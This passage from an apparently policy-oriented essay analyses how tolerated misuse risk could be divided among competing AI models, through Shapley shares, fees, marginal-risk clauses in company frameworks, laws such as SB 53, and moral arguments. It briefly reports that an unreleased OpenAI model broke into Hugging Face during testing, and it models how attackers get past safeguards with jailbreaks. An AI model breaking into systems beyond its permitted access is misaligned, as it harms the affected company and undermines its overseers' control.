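Limits that sum to R are also safe for models that fall between the first two rows, but they can be much too strict. Ten pure substitutes with a limit of 0.9 units each could add only 0.9 units together, a tenth of what society accepts. A regulator who can estimate the overlap can set higher limits. If four equally harmful models together add twice as much as one of them alone, they count as two models, and each can have a limit of 9/2 = 4.5 units. This assumes the overlap stays the same after developers reduce the harm.

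A regulator who can't estimate the overlap has to decide how much risk of exceeding R to accept. Suppose three equally harmful models are equally likely to be additive or pure substitutes. If each adds L units alone, the expected total is (3L + L)/2 = 2L, so a limit of 4.5 units per model keeps the expected total at 9. But if the models are additive, the total will be 13.5. Keeping the total within 9 in both cases requires a limit of 3 units or less per model.

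Imperfect safeguards can make substitutes behave almost as if they were additive. Take five models as capable as the one in the $68 billion estimate, each with safeguards that let through 1.5% of the harm. If the safeguards fail independently for different attackers, the proportion of harm that gets past at least one of them is

1 − 0.985⁵ = 7.3%,

which comes to nearly $5 billion a year. Each model is still at about $1 billion on its own. If the same skilled attackers get past all five sets of safeguards, and nobody else does, the total stays at about $1 billion. Evaluators could find out which case is closer to the truth by checking whether a jailbreak or false identity that works on one model also works on the others.

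Complements can pass both rules and still exceed the total limit together. For example, model P adds 0 units of risk alone and model Q adds 1, but together they add 10. Both meet a standalone limit of 9, and both meet limits of 4.5 each, which sum to 9. Lowering the limits would not help much, because P adds no risk alone and would pass any limit.

The regulator therefore has to test a new model together with those already available. If S is the set of existing models, it should permit model i only if

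v(S with i) ≤ R.

That is, the new model may add no more than the remaining room, R − v(S). When Q is available, 8 units remain and P would add 9, so the regulator would refuse P. For pure substitutes, this test gives the same result as a standalone limit of R, as long as the existing models are within the total. The test works for any harm function, but the regulator has to estimate the joint harm. It makes sense to start with combinations that attackers already use or that cover different stages of an attack.

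### Tests that every model can pass

Regulators might instead apply a limit directly to one of the attribution measures from earlier sections. But three such limits can together allow 12 units of risk when the tolerated total is 9.

| Test | Models | Result for each model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out limit of 3 | Two identical models, 12 units each alone | 0, pass | 12 |
| Incremental limit of 4 | Four releases that each add 3 units | 3, pass | 12 |
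| Shapley limit of 3 | Five identical models, 12 units each alone | 2.4, pass | 12 |

The leave-one-out test fails because either of the two identical models can replace the other. Both models would pass even if each would add 1,000 units on its own.

The incremental test fails because its baseline rises with each release. Limiting each release to the remaining room, instead of a fixed amount, would solve this. After three releases the total would reach 9, leaving no room, and the regulator would refuse the fourth.

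The Shapley test becomes easier to pass as similar models accumulate. *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (2026) objects that the Shapley value gives credit to a redundant model, but for a regulator setting limits, the problem is that the model's share is too small. With a hundred identical models, each could pass even if it would add 300 units on its own.

A standalone limit can be too strict. Suppose C is an open-weight model and a rival wants to release an equally harmful model, C′. A standalone limit of 9 would block C′ even though attackers would have 12 units of help either way. Society would lose the benefits of C′ without preventing any harm. The case for blocking C′ is stronger if C is closed, because C's developer could still make C safe. If C′ were also released, the total would not fall until both developers acted.

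### Limits on Shapley shares

Shapley shares can still be a sound basis for limits if the limits sum to R. Give each model i a limit cᵢ on its share φᵢ. Because the shares sum to the total,

v(N) = Σφᵢ ≤ Σcᵢ ≤ R.

This holds for substitutes, additive models and complements, as long as the regulator recalculates both the shares and the limits whenever a new model arrives or an existing one changes significantly.

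Recalculating shares and limits when a new model arrives does not change whether identical substitutes comply. Three such models at 9 units each have shares of 3, equal to their limits of 3. If a fourth arrives, the shares and limits all fall to 2.25, so every model still complies. With n identical substitutes, limiting each share to R/n is equivalent to limiting each model's standalone risk to R.

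Suppose harms are additive, the total limit is 9 units, and three models already add 3 units each. If a fourth model would add another 3, the equal limit for each model falls to 2.25 units, while each model's attributed share stays at 3. Either each developer cuts its model's harm by a quarter, or the regulator keeps the fourth model out. If one of the existing models is open-weight, its developer can't reduce its 3 units, so the other three models have to split the remaining 6, at 2 units each.

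When models are complements, a new model can push an existing one over its limit. Q alone has a share of 1 unit. When P arrives, Q's share rises to 5.5 and P's is 4.5. If each has a limit of 4.5, P complies and Q doesn't, although Q came first and hasn't changed. A rival's safeguards can have the same effect. The earlier improvement to B raised C's share from 6.5 to 8, which would put C over a limit of 7. Developers would find it hard to plan if other companies' decisions could suddenly put them over their limits.

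A regulator could protect existing models by restricting only the newcomer. This is predictable, but it rewards companies for releasing early to claim part of the total, and it could keep out a better model. Proportional cuts treat everyone alike, but each new model could tighten the limits on existing ones. If the aim is to get the most benefit from 9 units of harm, and the harms are additive, the regulator should first restrict the model with the least benefit per unit of harm, regardless of when it was released.

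Developers could also trade their allowances, but trading standalone allowances can raise total risk when models are substitutes. Suppose B and C each have a standalone limit of 9, which keeps total risk at 9. B's developer cuts B to 6 and sells the unused 3 units to C's developer, who lets C rise to 12. The allowances still sum to 18, but attackers use C, so total risk is now 12. Trading limits on Shapley shares avoids this problem because those limits still sum to R after the trade, provided the regulator recalculates the shares.

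### How water regulators divide a total

US regulators already divide limits of this kind among sources of water pollution. EPA's *Overview of Total Maximum Daily Loads (TMDLs)* describes a calculation of how much of a pollutant can enter a river or lake without breaking water quality standards. The total has three parts:

total load = allocations to point sources + allocations to other sources + margin of safety.

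The regulator generally turns the allocations for point sources, such as factories and sewage treatment works, into binding permit limits. For other sources, such as diffuse runoff and natural background, EPA describes a mixture of regulation, voluntary work and incentives such as cost sharing.

An AI regulator could do something similar with R. Out of 9 units, it might hold back 1 as a margin for estimation errors, set aside 3 for open-weight models that nobody can recall, and divide the other 5 among closed models. A permit can't control open-weight models after release, just as it can't control diffuse pollution, so funding defences may reduce risk more than a rule for the original developer.

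Water rules also cover how to make room for new dischargers. When water doesn't meet its standards and a regulator has already allocated the pollutant load, the Code of Federal Regulations (2010) requires a new discharger to show that enough of the allocation remains and that existing dischargers have schedules for bringing the water into compliance. For AI, a newcomer would need enough of the total allowed risk to remain, and developers already using too much of it would need deadlines for cutting back. The Wisconsin Department of Natural Resources has defined a "reserve capacity" for new or expanding sources, so that existing ones do not use up the total load.

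Both approaches still require political choices. The Code of Vermont Rules sets priorities for dividing capacity, including equity among existing dischargers, comparable capacity for future growth and the best ratio of benefit to cost. These aims can conflict, since reserving capacity for future growth means tighter limits on existing dischargers.

Water pollution is easier to divide because amounts of the same pollutant add up, so if two factories each discharge a tonne, the river receives two tonnes. Splitting R the same way among AI models that are pure substitutes would be needlessly strict. After holding back a margin of 1 unit, the regulator could allow each model 8 units on its own and still keep the total within 9.

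### Why one safe model may not lower the total

Limits that apply to all models at once can reduce harm where one developer acting alone can't. Suppose A, B and C are available, along with C′, an equally harmful rival to C from a different developer. The table shows the Shapley shares before and after developers make their models completely safe.

| Safe models | A | B | C | C′ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
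| None | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| C only | 2 | 3.5 | 0 | 6.5 | 12 |
| C and C′ | 3 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 9 |

When C's developer acts alone, C's share falls from 4 to 0, but attackers move to C′ and the total stays at 12. When the developer of C′ also acts, attackers switch to B and the total drops to 9. Together the two developers prevent 3 units of harm, though neither would prevent any alone.

A fall in one model's share of the risk is therefore poor evidence that total risk has fallen. C's developer could truthfully report that it had eliminated its share, and a regulator who looked only at that figure would credit it with reducing risk by 4 units. The regulator should also report the total.

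C's safeguards still have some value because they allow later safeguards on C′ to reduce harm, and they may help immediately if some attackers don't switch.

Common limits make it easier for both developers to act. Anterola and colleagues argue that companies face pressure to match a rival's weaker safeguards, and that shared minimum thresholds would reduce this pressure. Their proposed threshold for cyber risk would require stronger safeguards once a model could reliably complete some runs of a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. Equally capable models would reach that threshold together, so C and C′ would both need the stronger safeguards. If C′ will be open-weight, its developer would have to add them before release.

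### Fees based on shares

Regulators could also charge developers for risk and let them choose between paying and adding safeguards. Suppose the fee equals the harm attributed to a model, and making a model completely safe costs its developer 1 unit a year. The table shows what C's developer would pay in fees and safeguard costs.

| Basis of the fee | C unsafe, C′ unsafe | C safe, C′ unsafe | C unsafe, C′ safe | Both safe |
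|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out contribution | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Shapley share | 4 | 1 | 6.5 | 1 |
| Standalone contribution | 12 | 1 | 12 | 1 |

Under a leave-one-out fee, C's developer has a reason to add safeguards only if C′ is already safe. The developer of C′ faces the same choice, so both may do nothing, pay nothing and leave the total at 12. If each trusted the other to add safeguards, both would add them, because each would then pay 1 unit rather than 3. A Shapley fee avoids this problem by making safeguards the cheaper option whatever the other developer does.

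A standalone fee also encourages both to act. But if nobody did, the government would collect 39 units from the four developers for 12 units of harm, whereas Shapley fees always add up to the total harm.

However, Shapley fees can lead developers to spend too much on safeguards. If safeguards cost 3.5 units per model instead of 1, C's developer would still buy them to avoid a fee of 4, and the developer of C′ would buy them to avoid a fee of 6.5. Together they would spend 7 units a year to prevent 3 units of harm. A lower fee rate would reduce this waste but would no longer raise enough to cover the harm.

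B's developer could also object that its fee rises from 2.5 to 6 units as C and C′ become safe, although B hasn't changed and the total has fallen. If B's developer invented a better safeguard and shared it with those rivals, its own fee would more than double. The regulator could freeze the fees for A and B at 1.5 and 2.5 units, but would then raise only 4 of the 9 units. It might be better to pay developers for safeguards they share.

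Other industries fund compensation without tracing every injury to its source. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) suggests that compensation for AI harms of uncertain cause could follow the US vaccine fund, which is financed by a tax on every dose, or the compulsory pooled insurance for nuclear operators. The paper reports that about 60% of the vaccine fund's awards come from settlements in which the government doesn't find that a vaccine caused the injury. A similar AI fund could compensate victims even when investigators couldn't identify the attacker's model.

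How the fund charges developers affects their incentives. An equal charge for every developer would give none of them a reason to add safeguards. A charge for each use, like the tax on each vaccine dose, would fall most heavily on popular models, including ones that are useless to attackers, and would miss open-weight models running on private computers. The fund could use Shapley shares to adjust payments for how dangerous each model is. These percentages are less sensitive to assumptions about overlap than the amounts of harm are, so the fund could estimate its total costs separately and use the shares only to divide them.

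Fees are a weaker way to keep the total within R, because a developer can pay and carry on. An annual fee also gives an open-weight developer no reason to make a model safer once others have copies of it. A charge at release for the harm expected over the model's life would encourage the developer to make it safer beforehand, but the size of the charge would depend on a forecast of how soon an equally useful rival will appear.

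## How company frameworks and laws count risk from other models

Neither the leading companies' safety frameworks nor the main laws on frontier AI divide a total amount of tolerated risk among developers. Each framework or law applies to one developer at a time, so it must specify how that developer should treat models it doesn't control. The developer might ignore them, measure its own model against them, or treat a rival's weak safeguards as a reason to relax its own. Marginal-risk clauses let a developer take account of the risk other models already pose.

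### OpenAI's fixed threshold and adjustable safeguards

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers risks of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a model with "High" capability in biology or hacking. For a model with "Critical" capability, it also needs safeguards during development.

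OpenAI counts a model as High in biology if it gives people with basic training meaningful help compared with a fixed baseline, "unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021". That date is before ChatGPT, so a rival's new model can't stop an OpenAI model from counting as High. In the running example, the closest match is the baseline of existing non-AI tools, under which model C adds 10 units however many equal models are on the market.

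Competitors' models can affect which safeguards OpenAI's framework requires for a High model. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of senior staff, advises on whether the safeguards are good enough. Among other evidence, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning other companies' models that have crossed the same threshold and what the public knows about their safeguards. OpenAI doesn't specify how much weight the group should give this evidence.

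Under a separate clause on marginal risk, OpenAI may lower its own requirements if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. The change applies only to the area in question, and OpenAI must first judge that it "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". OpenAI must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to validate that they are.

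The first of these conditions resembles a leave-one-out test, applied to a change in safeguards instead of a whole model. OpenAI is responsible for the harm its change adds, taking the rival's behaviour as given. If attackers can already get everything they want from the rival's model, the change may add no harm. OpenAI would still have to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, which limits the damage if it has misjudged how attackers choose between models.

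When OpenAI announced the clause, it summarised it as "we may adjust our requirements", and Fortune (2025) reported criticism of that statement. The clause's conditions address part of the criticism, but they apply only when OpenAI formally lowers its requirements. The advisory group could also find a model's safeguards sufficient partly because rivals' safeguards are worse, and the framework does not require a special public notice in that case. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases, though it may redact or summarise it.

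OpenAI is now replacing these rules. In August 2026 it said that the framework, most of which dates from December 2023, no longer fitted the systems it was building (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). During testing, one of its unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI kept using the old thresholds in the meantime. In September it announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for hacking. At the end of that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described a framework for its new training practices as still in progress.

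In November OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which covers models from training to public release. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), a model and its safeguards must pass one safety review before moving from research to use by employees and another before public release. Outside parties also test the most capable models and their protections against misuse. None of the measures EconoTimes describes depends on what other developers do. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published the full replacement for the 2025 framework or withdrawn the clause, so the 2025 conditions are still the best guide to how a rival's release could change OpenAI's safeguards.

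### Anthropic's separation of plans and recommendations

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels. The commitment concerned absolute risk, but Anthropic could lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection, because Anthropic would then add little to the risk.

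Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026 and made reasoning about what other developers do central to it. The July version (Anthropic, 2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic wants everyone to follow the recommendations but "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation had not yet arisen.

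Some of Anthropic's plans set minimum protections. For models that could help people with basic technical training make known biological or chemical weapons, the company says it will maintain or improve its existing protections, which include classifiers that block dangerous requests, exemptions only for trusted users, and security against model theft. Weaker protections on a rival's model don't change this plan, although Anthropic's board can change the policy.

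The industry recommendations are less clear about the baseline. Under them, a developer should make a strong argument that, for known weapons, its products or the theft of its model won't make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. Whether that is true depends on what those people could otherwise use. If an equally harmful model, C′, is already available, C might not make anyone more likely to succeed, although it clearly would compared with a world without AI.

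Anthropic does specify a baseline for novel weapons. A model meets the threshold if a well-funded team could use it to do work that, with only the best AI models of 2023, would require a world-leading specialist. This baseline is fixed, like OpenAI's, but it includes some AI. In the running example, switching from OpenAI's baseline date to Anthropic's would reduce C's contribution from 10 units to 6, because model A was available in 2023.

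Anthropic also restricts how it may argue from marginal risk. It publishes a Risk Report on its models every three to six months, and promises to admit there when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if the model contributes little to the total. If Anthropic concludes that industry-wide risk is high, and justifies going ahead partly because other models pose the risk anyway, it must compare its models and safeguards with competitors' and explain how the comparison affected its decision. It must also describe the benefits of continuing and what it has done to encourage regulation.

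The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, normally approve a Risk Report. If marginal-risk analysis plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must approve it too. Since April 2026, the trust has also been able to demand an outside review of a report. These rules make it harder to rely on marginal risk quietly, but they set no maximum for the risk that the board and the trust may accept. Unlike OpenAI's rules, they also do not require the company to stay more protective than a rival whose behaviour prompted a policy change.

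Anthropic's other commitments about competitors can only raise its standards:

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a clear lead with a "highly capable" model | Delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained |
| All rivals with highly capable models can make such an argument | Match or exceed their overall risk reduction, delaying if necessary |
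| One rival has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

"Highly capable" here means, roughly, able to automate AI research, so the first two commitments don't yet cover a model that is dangerous only because it helps with hacking or biology. The second commitment also depends on the least careful competitor. If three of four competitors had excellent safeguards and the fourth had poor ones, Anthropic would no longer have to delay until it matched the three. Anthropic clarified in April that it could still choose to pause.

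*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), expresses concern that other companies will use the new policy as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. On balance, though, GovAI prefers honesty about a company's constraints to commitments the company won't keep. That seems right about the policy as a document, since a promise to stop regardless of rivals means little if the company would abandon it as soon as it became expensive. But an unconditional promise also gives employees and the public something more definite to hold the company to than a conditional one does.

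### Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind put a similar condition in its Frontier Safety Framework, including the September 2025 version. The company recommended some safeguards to the whole industry because they would protect society only if all relevant developers adopted them. Its own adoption could depend on whether others did the same. The condition is broader than OpenAI's clause because it could apply if other companies generally failed to adopt the protections, even if no rival had released a dangerous model.

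The argument is stronger for some safeguards than others. If thieves can steal an equally useful model from a less secure company, better security at Google DeepMind may barely reduce their options. Monitoring users can help even if an attacker then switches models, because it can reveal who is planning the attack and let the company warn the victim.

Under Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, a model was in the most serious risk category if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario and Meta couldn't reduce that risk enough under its planned release. Meta would then stop developing the model. Because of the word "uniquely", a model could avoid this category simply because an equivalent model already enabled the same attack.

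Meta also counted only outcomes that attackers couldn't achieve with existing tools and resources. OpenAI drew partly on Meta's criteria, but its framework added that a "net new" outcome must be impossible with existing tools "without access to frontier AI". An outcome can therefore count even if attackers could already achieve it with a rival's frontier model. Under Meta's wording, an analyst could argue that rival models are existing tools and exclude that outcome.

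### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will "materially contribute" to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve particular conduct, such as the model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

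The single-incident rule leaves out much of the harm that aggregate attribution is meant to divide among models and developers. A thousand attacks that each cause $2 million in damage add up to $2 billion, but none of them meets the threshold. A model that helps criminals with all of them could be responsible for a large share of expected harm without posing a catastrophic risk as the law defines it.

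SB 53 does not count risk from information that a model outputs if the same information is publicly available in a substantially similar form "from a source other than a foundation model". A developer can therefore point to a textbook or website, but not to a rival's chatbot, an open-weight model or its own earlier models. This exclusion doesn't widen when companies release more capable models.

The exclusion covers information, but models can also carry out tasks, so it doesn't resolve every case. An AI agent that breaks into a network by itself does the work of the attack as well as providing knowledge. Its developer might argue that the agent didn't materially contribute to the attack because the attacker could have used an equivalent agent from another company. The law doesn't define "materially contribute" or explicitly rule out this argument.

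The argument still looks weak. A model can contribute to an attack even if another model could have taken its place, just as a getaway driver contributes to a robbery even if other drivers were available. The information exclusion also counts against the argument. Legislators considered what attackers could get elsewhere and deliberately left foundation models out of the list of excuses, so it would be odd if a more general phrase let developers use rival models as an excuse.

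SB 53 also excludes harm that a frontier model causes in combination with other software if the model didn't materially contribute to the harm. If an attack needs two complementary models, such as P and Q, each contributes to the result. Neither developer can then rely on this exclusion merely because the other model was also necessary, and the law doesn't divide the harm between them.

SB 53's wording largely prevents a developer from using rival models to exclude a risk from the law's definition, but the developer can still consider them when choosing safeguards. The law leaves those choices mostly to the developer's published framework, which could include a marginal-risk clause as long as the developer followed the conditions it had published. If the developer materially changed the framework, it would have to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

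The largest developers keep their legal frameworks separate from their broader safety policies. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company complies with the new laws, while its Preparedness Framework sets out the company's own approach and may define catastrophic risk differently. Anthropic also handles SB 53's definition in a separate document. A reader who wants to know whether a company may weaken a safeguard has to check both documents, because the legal framework may still require a safeguard that the voluntary policy allows the company to weaken.

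New York's RAISE Act was originally stricter. The bill that legislators passed in 2025 would have prohibited a developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A court might then have had to decide whether a risk was unreasonable when rival models already posed it. The amended act replaces the prohibition with transparency duties close to California's and uses a similar definition of catastrophic risk. The question of rival models is less urgent under the amended act because a developer mainly has to disclose and follow its own rules.

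### The EU's reference models

Companies can voluntarily follow the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. Those that sign its safety chapter must decide before release whether a model's systemic risks are acceptable. They set and must justify their own criteria, which include measurable risk tiers. OpenAI (2026) cites the Code as one of the two sets of requirements behind its Frontier Governance Framework.

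The Code does let a developer compare its model with another, but for a different purpose from a marginal-risk clause. A developer may do a lighter assessment if its new model is at least as safe as a "safe reference model". In general, the reference model must have been on the market before the Code appeared, or a full assessment must have found its risks acceptable. There must also be no good reason to doubt the reference model's safety.

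The developer also needs detailed knowledge of the reference model, including its capabilities and safeguards. The Code assumes developers have this knowledge of their own models, but they will rarely have it of a competitor's closed model. The new model must perform no better than the reference model on relevant tests, within a negligible margin, and have no known differences likely to raise the risk.

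This reverses the comparison in a marginal-risk clause, under which a dangerous model C′ already on the market can make C's marginal contribution to risk zero. Here, C′ can't serve as a safe reference model for C, because C's developer benefits from the comparison only if C is as safe as a model whose risk somebody has already found acceptable.

The rule still doesn't limit total risk, which can grow with the number of models that are as safe as the reference model. The Code also lets each signatory set its own criteria for acceptable risk. A company could try to include the availability of rival models in those criteria, but it would have to defend that choice to the EU's AI Office.

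### Pre-release testing in the United States

A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework under which the US government would get access to leading models up to 30 days before release. In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. The public therefore can't tell whether government testers compare a model with its rivals, which baseline they use, or what result would lead them to object to a release.

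In the running example, the testers would attribute very different amounts of harm to model C depending on which of this section's baselines they applied to the hacking group.

| Baseline | Closest existing rule | Harm C adds |
|---|---|---|
| Non-AI tools | OpenAI's biology threshold; California's exclusion for public information | 10 |
| AI models of 2023 | Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons | 6 |
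| Rival models available now | OpenAI's marginal-risk clause | 3 |
| Rival models available now, including an equal of C | Meta's "uniquely enable" test | 0 |

If the limit were 5 units, the government would object to C under the first two baselines and accept it under the others. The rules cover different risks, so the figures compare only their baselines. But the public would learn very little from a test report that gave one of these numbers without its baseline.

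### The case for taking rivals into account

Marginal-risk clauses rest on the sound observation that stronger safeguards on one model may prevent little harm if people can misuse a substitute instead. These safeguards still cost the developer money and block some legitimate users, so the developer might fall behind less careful companies.

Safeguards can use enough computing power for this to matter. Constantin reported that OpenAI's new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed for its most capable training runs. That monitoring is mainly meant to catch models that misbehave, not criminals who misuse them, but it gives an idea of the scale. A company that runs such monitoring has less computing power for everything else than a rival that doesn't.

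*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) gives a broader reason for a careful developer to stay competitive. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that the company can reduce total risk by publishing safety methods and making other companies want to copy its practices. For example, he has found that when recruits tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic, those companies become much more interested in that practice.

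In the running example, suppose C adds 3 units of harm, but its developer's methods lead other companies to cut theirs by 4. If the developer left the market, the total would rise by 1 unit, so its leave-one-out contribution is −1. Amodei acknowledges that leading the field also accelerates it. If that acceleration adds 2 units, the developer's contribution becomes +1, a net increase in harm. The effects on other companies are hard to measure, and a company's leaders have an interest in judging them favourably.

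This argument supports staying in the market more than it supports weak safeguards, because a company that has influence by setting a good example loses some of that influence when it relaxes its own standards.

### How standards can fall together

The main objection to a clause like OpenAI's is that every developer can cite the others to justify weakening its own safeguards. For example, suppose three equally capable models would each add 12 units of harm without safeguards. Two careful developers let 10% of that harm through, and the third lets through 50%. Under the clause, the careful developers might each weaken their safeguards until they let through 49%, which is still slightly better than the third.

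| Careful developers that weaken their safeguards | Total harm if the same attackers get past every model's safeguards | Total harm if safeguards fail independently |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 6 | 7.1 |
| One | 6 | 9.2 |
| Both | 6 | 10.4 |

In the middle column, everyone who gets past a careful developer's safeguards could have used the third model anyway, so weakening those safeguards adds nothing. In the last column, each model gives attackers another chance, so the first developer to weaken its safeguards adds 2.1 units and the second adds 1.2. The second can truthfully report a smaller increase because the first has already made the situation worse.

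The disagreement about marginal-risk clauses is therefore partly about evidence. A developer that wants to use such a clause should first find out which column is more accurate. OpenAI's condition about overall risk would prohibit both changes in the last column if the company treated 1 or 2 units as meaningful. The condition sets no numerical threshold, and limiting each change separately has the moving-baseline problem described earlier.

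A requirement to stay more protective than the rival prevents safeguards from declining endlessly among companies that all follow it. None of them can use the clause to become the least careful developer, so only the company that is already the least careful can lower the minimum. But the others can all weaken their safeguards until they are only slightly more protective than that company. Developers also often lack the knowledge they need to meet the requirement, because companies keep many details of their safeguards secret.

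If the requirement applies continuously, the other two developers would have to strengthen their safeguards again if the third improved its own so that only 10% of the harm got through. A regulator could make this explicit by giving any relaxation an expiry date, after which the developer would need new evidence about its rivals. Open-weight releases are the hardest case, because they are irreversible and the reason for the relaxation might never disappear.

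### Whether anyone has used a clause

No company appears to have publicly invoked a marginal-risk clause to lower its safeguards. In July 2026, Anthropic still described the situation that motivated its new policy as hypothetical. OpenAI would have to acknowledge using its clause, so the lack of an announcement is some evidence that it hasn't. It is weaker evidence that rivals have had no influence, because OpenAI's advisory group can also consider them in ordinary reviews.

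Events in the autumn of 2026 partly tested OpenAI's clause. GLM-5.3, the open-weight model with strong hacking abilities and weak safeguards, came close to meeting the clause's conditions. OpenAI nevertheless strengthened its protections over the same period, and EconoTimes reports that the company held back models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Astra was already at the Critical level for hacking, so OpenAI may have judged that GLM-5.3 wasn't a close substitute. Public concern about the Hugging Face break-in gave the company another reason to be careful.

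Both companies now argue for common rules that would make such clauses less necessary. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes a proposal in which OpenAI argues that a developer holding back alone can fall behind, and that all developers should have to show adequate safeguards before going beyond agreed limits. OpenAI leaves open the exact threshold and how developers would pass the first check. It has also promised to work with other developers on voluntary standards, with or without government support.

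Amodei proposes legislation that includes risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators working inside companies, and limits on the pace of development. Common rules like these would help most where models are close substitutes. They would have to cover open-weight developers and companies in other countries. Otherwise, each developer bound by the rules could still argue that a developer outside them offers a model with the same risk.

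## Moral responsibility when another developer would have sufficed

A developer criticised for releasing a dangerous model may answer, "If we did not release it, someone else would." Suppose C's developer releases C knowing that a rival will offer C′, which is just as useful to attackers. With C′ on the market, C adds no harm on the leave-one-out measure, so the developer may well be right about the facts, but it is less clear that those facts excuse the release.

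The defence is much older than AI. Glover (1975), in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, considered a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist admits that it would be better if nobody did this research, but correctly points out that somebody else would otherwise take the job. Glover worried that this would excuse almost anything, since somebody will always be willing to work as a hired killer or run a gas chamber. Few people would accept the excuse in those cases, but it is hard to say what is wrong with it, especially for consequentialists, who judge acts by their results.

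### Looking for a difference

Glover treats acts that make a tiny difference separately from acts that make none. In one example, a hundred armed bandits each steal one villager's lunch, a bowl of 100 beans. A week later, each bandit instead takes a single bean from each of the 100 bowls. No villager would notice the loss of one bean, so every bandit claims to have harmed nobody, yet the villagers go just as hungry. Glover concludes that a fraction of a noticeable harm still counts, even if nobody could notice it by itself.

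The same reasoning applies to additive models. A developer whose model causes 1% of a large total harm has caused that much harm, however small it looks beside the rest. Pure substitutes are more like surplus votes for a candidate who has already won, because they don't change the outcome.

For acts of that kind, Glover looks for side effects. A scientist who refuses the weapons job could do something more useful, and a refusal on principle might influence colleagues. Acts may also spiral, each making the next more likely, as when a small party loses votes because it lost votes last time. Releases could spiral too, if each company treats the previous release as permission for its own.

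These effects can matter even when they are unlikely. Suppose there is a 10% chance that withholding C would persuade the developer of C′ to withhold it too. Attackers would then use B instead, and total harm would drop from 12 units a year to 9. Withholding C would therefore prevent 0.3 units of harm a year on average, which its developer should compare with the benefits of releasing C.

Glover accepts that side effects do not always defeat the defence. A scientist with no influence, a large family to support and no other prospects might do more good than harm by taking the job. Some people would still refuse, on what he calls the Solzhenitsyn principle, that evil may come into the world but not through them. Glover objects that people who follow this principle may avoid taking part in evil but leave others worse off. A careful AI developer that left the market on principle could do the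 same if less careful companies took over its customers.

Employees, like companies, can use the defence, since an AI company can usually replace an engineer who resigns. *Excuses, excuses*, an article about the professional identity of people who build AI, argues that the industry unjustifiably treats them as marginal moral agents.

### What developers do together

If no single release makes a difference, perhaps the releases should be judged as a group. In *Five mistakes in moral mathematics*, Parfit (1984) considered two people who shoot the same victim at the same moment, when either shot alone would have killed. Neither shooter made the death any more certain, but together they killed the victim. Parfit argued that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm. In *Impure Non-Identity Problem*, Tomlin (2022) describes a version in which five attackers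 stab Julius Caesar, when one stab would have been enough. Five developers who release equal 12-unit models are in a similar position.

One difficulty is deciding who belongs to the group. If a sixth developer releases a harmless model, the six together still add 12 units of harm. A natural fix is to count only the smallest group that could have prevented the harm by acting differently. In the running example, that group is C's developer alone for the top 3 units, B's and C's developers for the next 3, and all three developers for the first 6.

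Parfit later abandoned the appeal to groups. In the unfinished draft *What We Together Do* (1988), he says of the supposed error in other people's reasoning that "the mistake was mine". On his new view, a group can act wrongly in the sense that its members could together have produced a better result. But only individuals make decisions and deserve blame, so the practical question is what each person should do given what they have reason to believe.

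That makes the verdict on the two killers depend on what they knew:

- If neither knew about the other, each tried to commit murder, and each deserves as much blame as a successful murderer.
- If they agreed to shoot together, each made the other's shot more likely by agreeing, so each acted wrongly at that point.
- If each was certain that the other would shoot anyway, and they had no agreement, blame depends on why they shot.

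A developer that learns about C′ only after releasing C is in the first position, and cannot use C′ to excuse a decision it made without knowing about C′. Companies that publicly promise to match any rival's release are closer to the second position, because each helps cause the releases it later cites in its defence. The defence works best for a developer that has good evidence about a rival's plans and has done nothing to encourage them.

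Even then, the developer needs to be very confident. Suppose five developers each have a 12-unit model, attackers have no other AI, and withholding one model costs society 1 unit a year in lost benefits. If p is the probability that the other four will all withhold theirs, the expected gain from withholding the fifth is

12p − 1,

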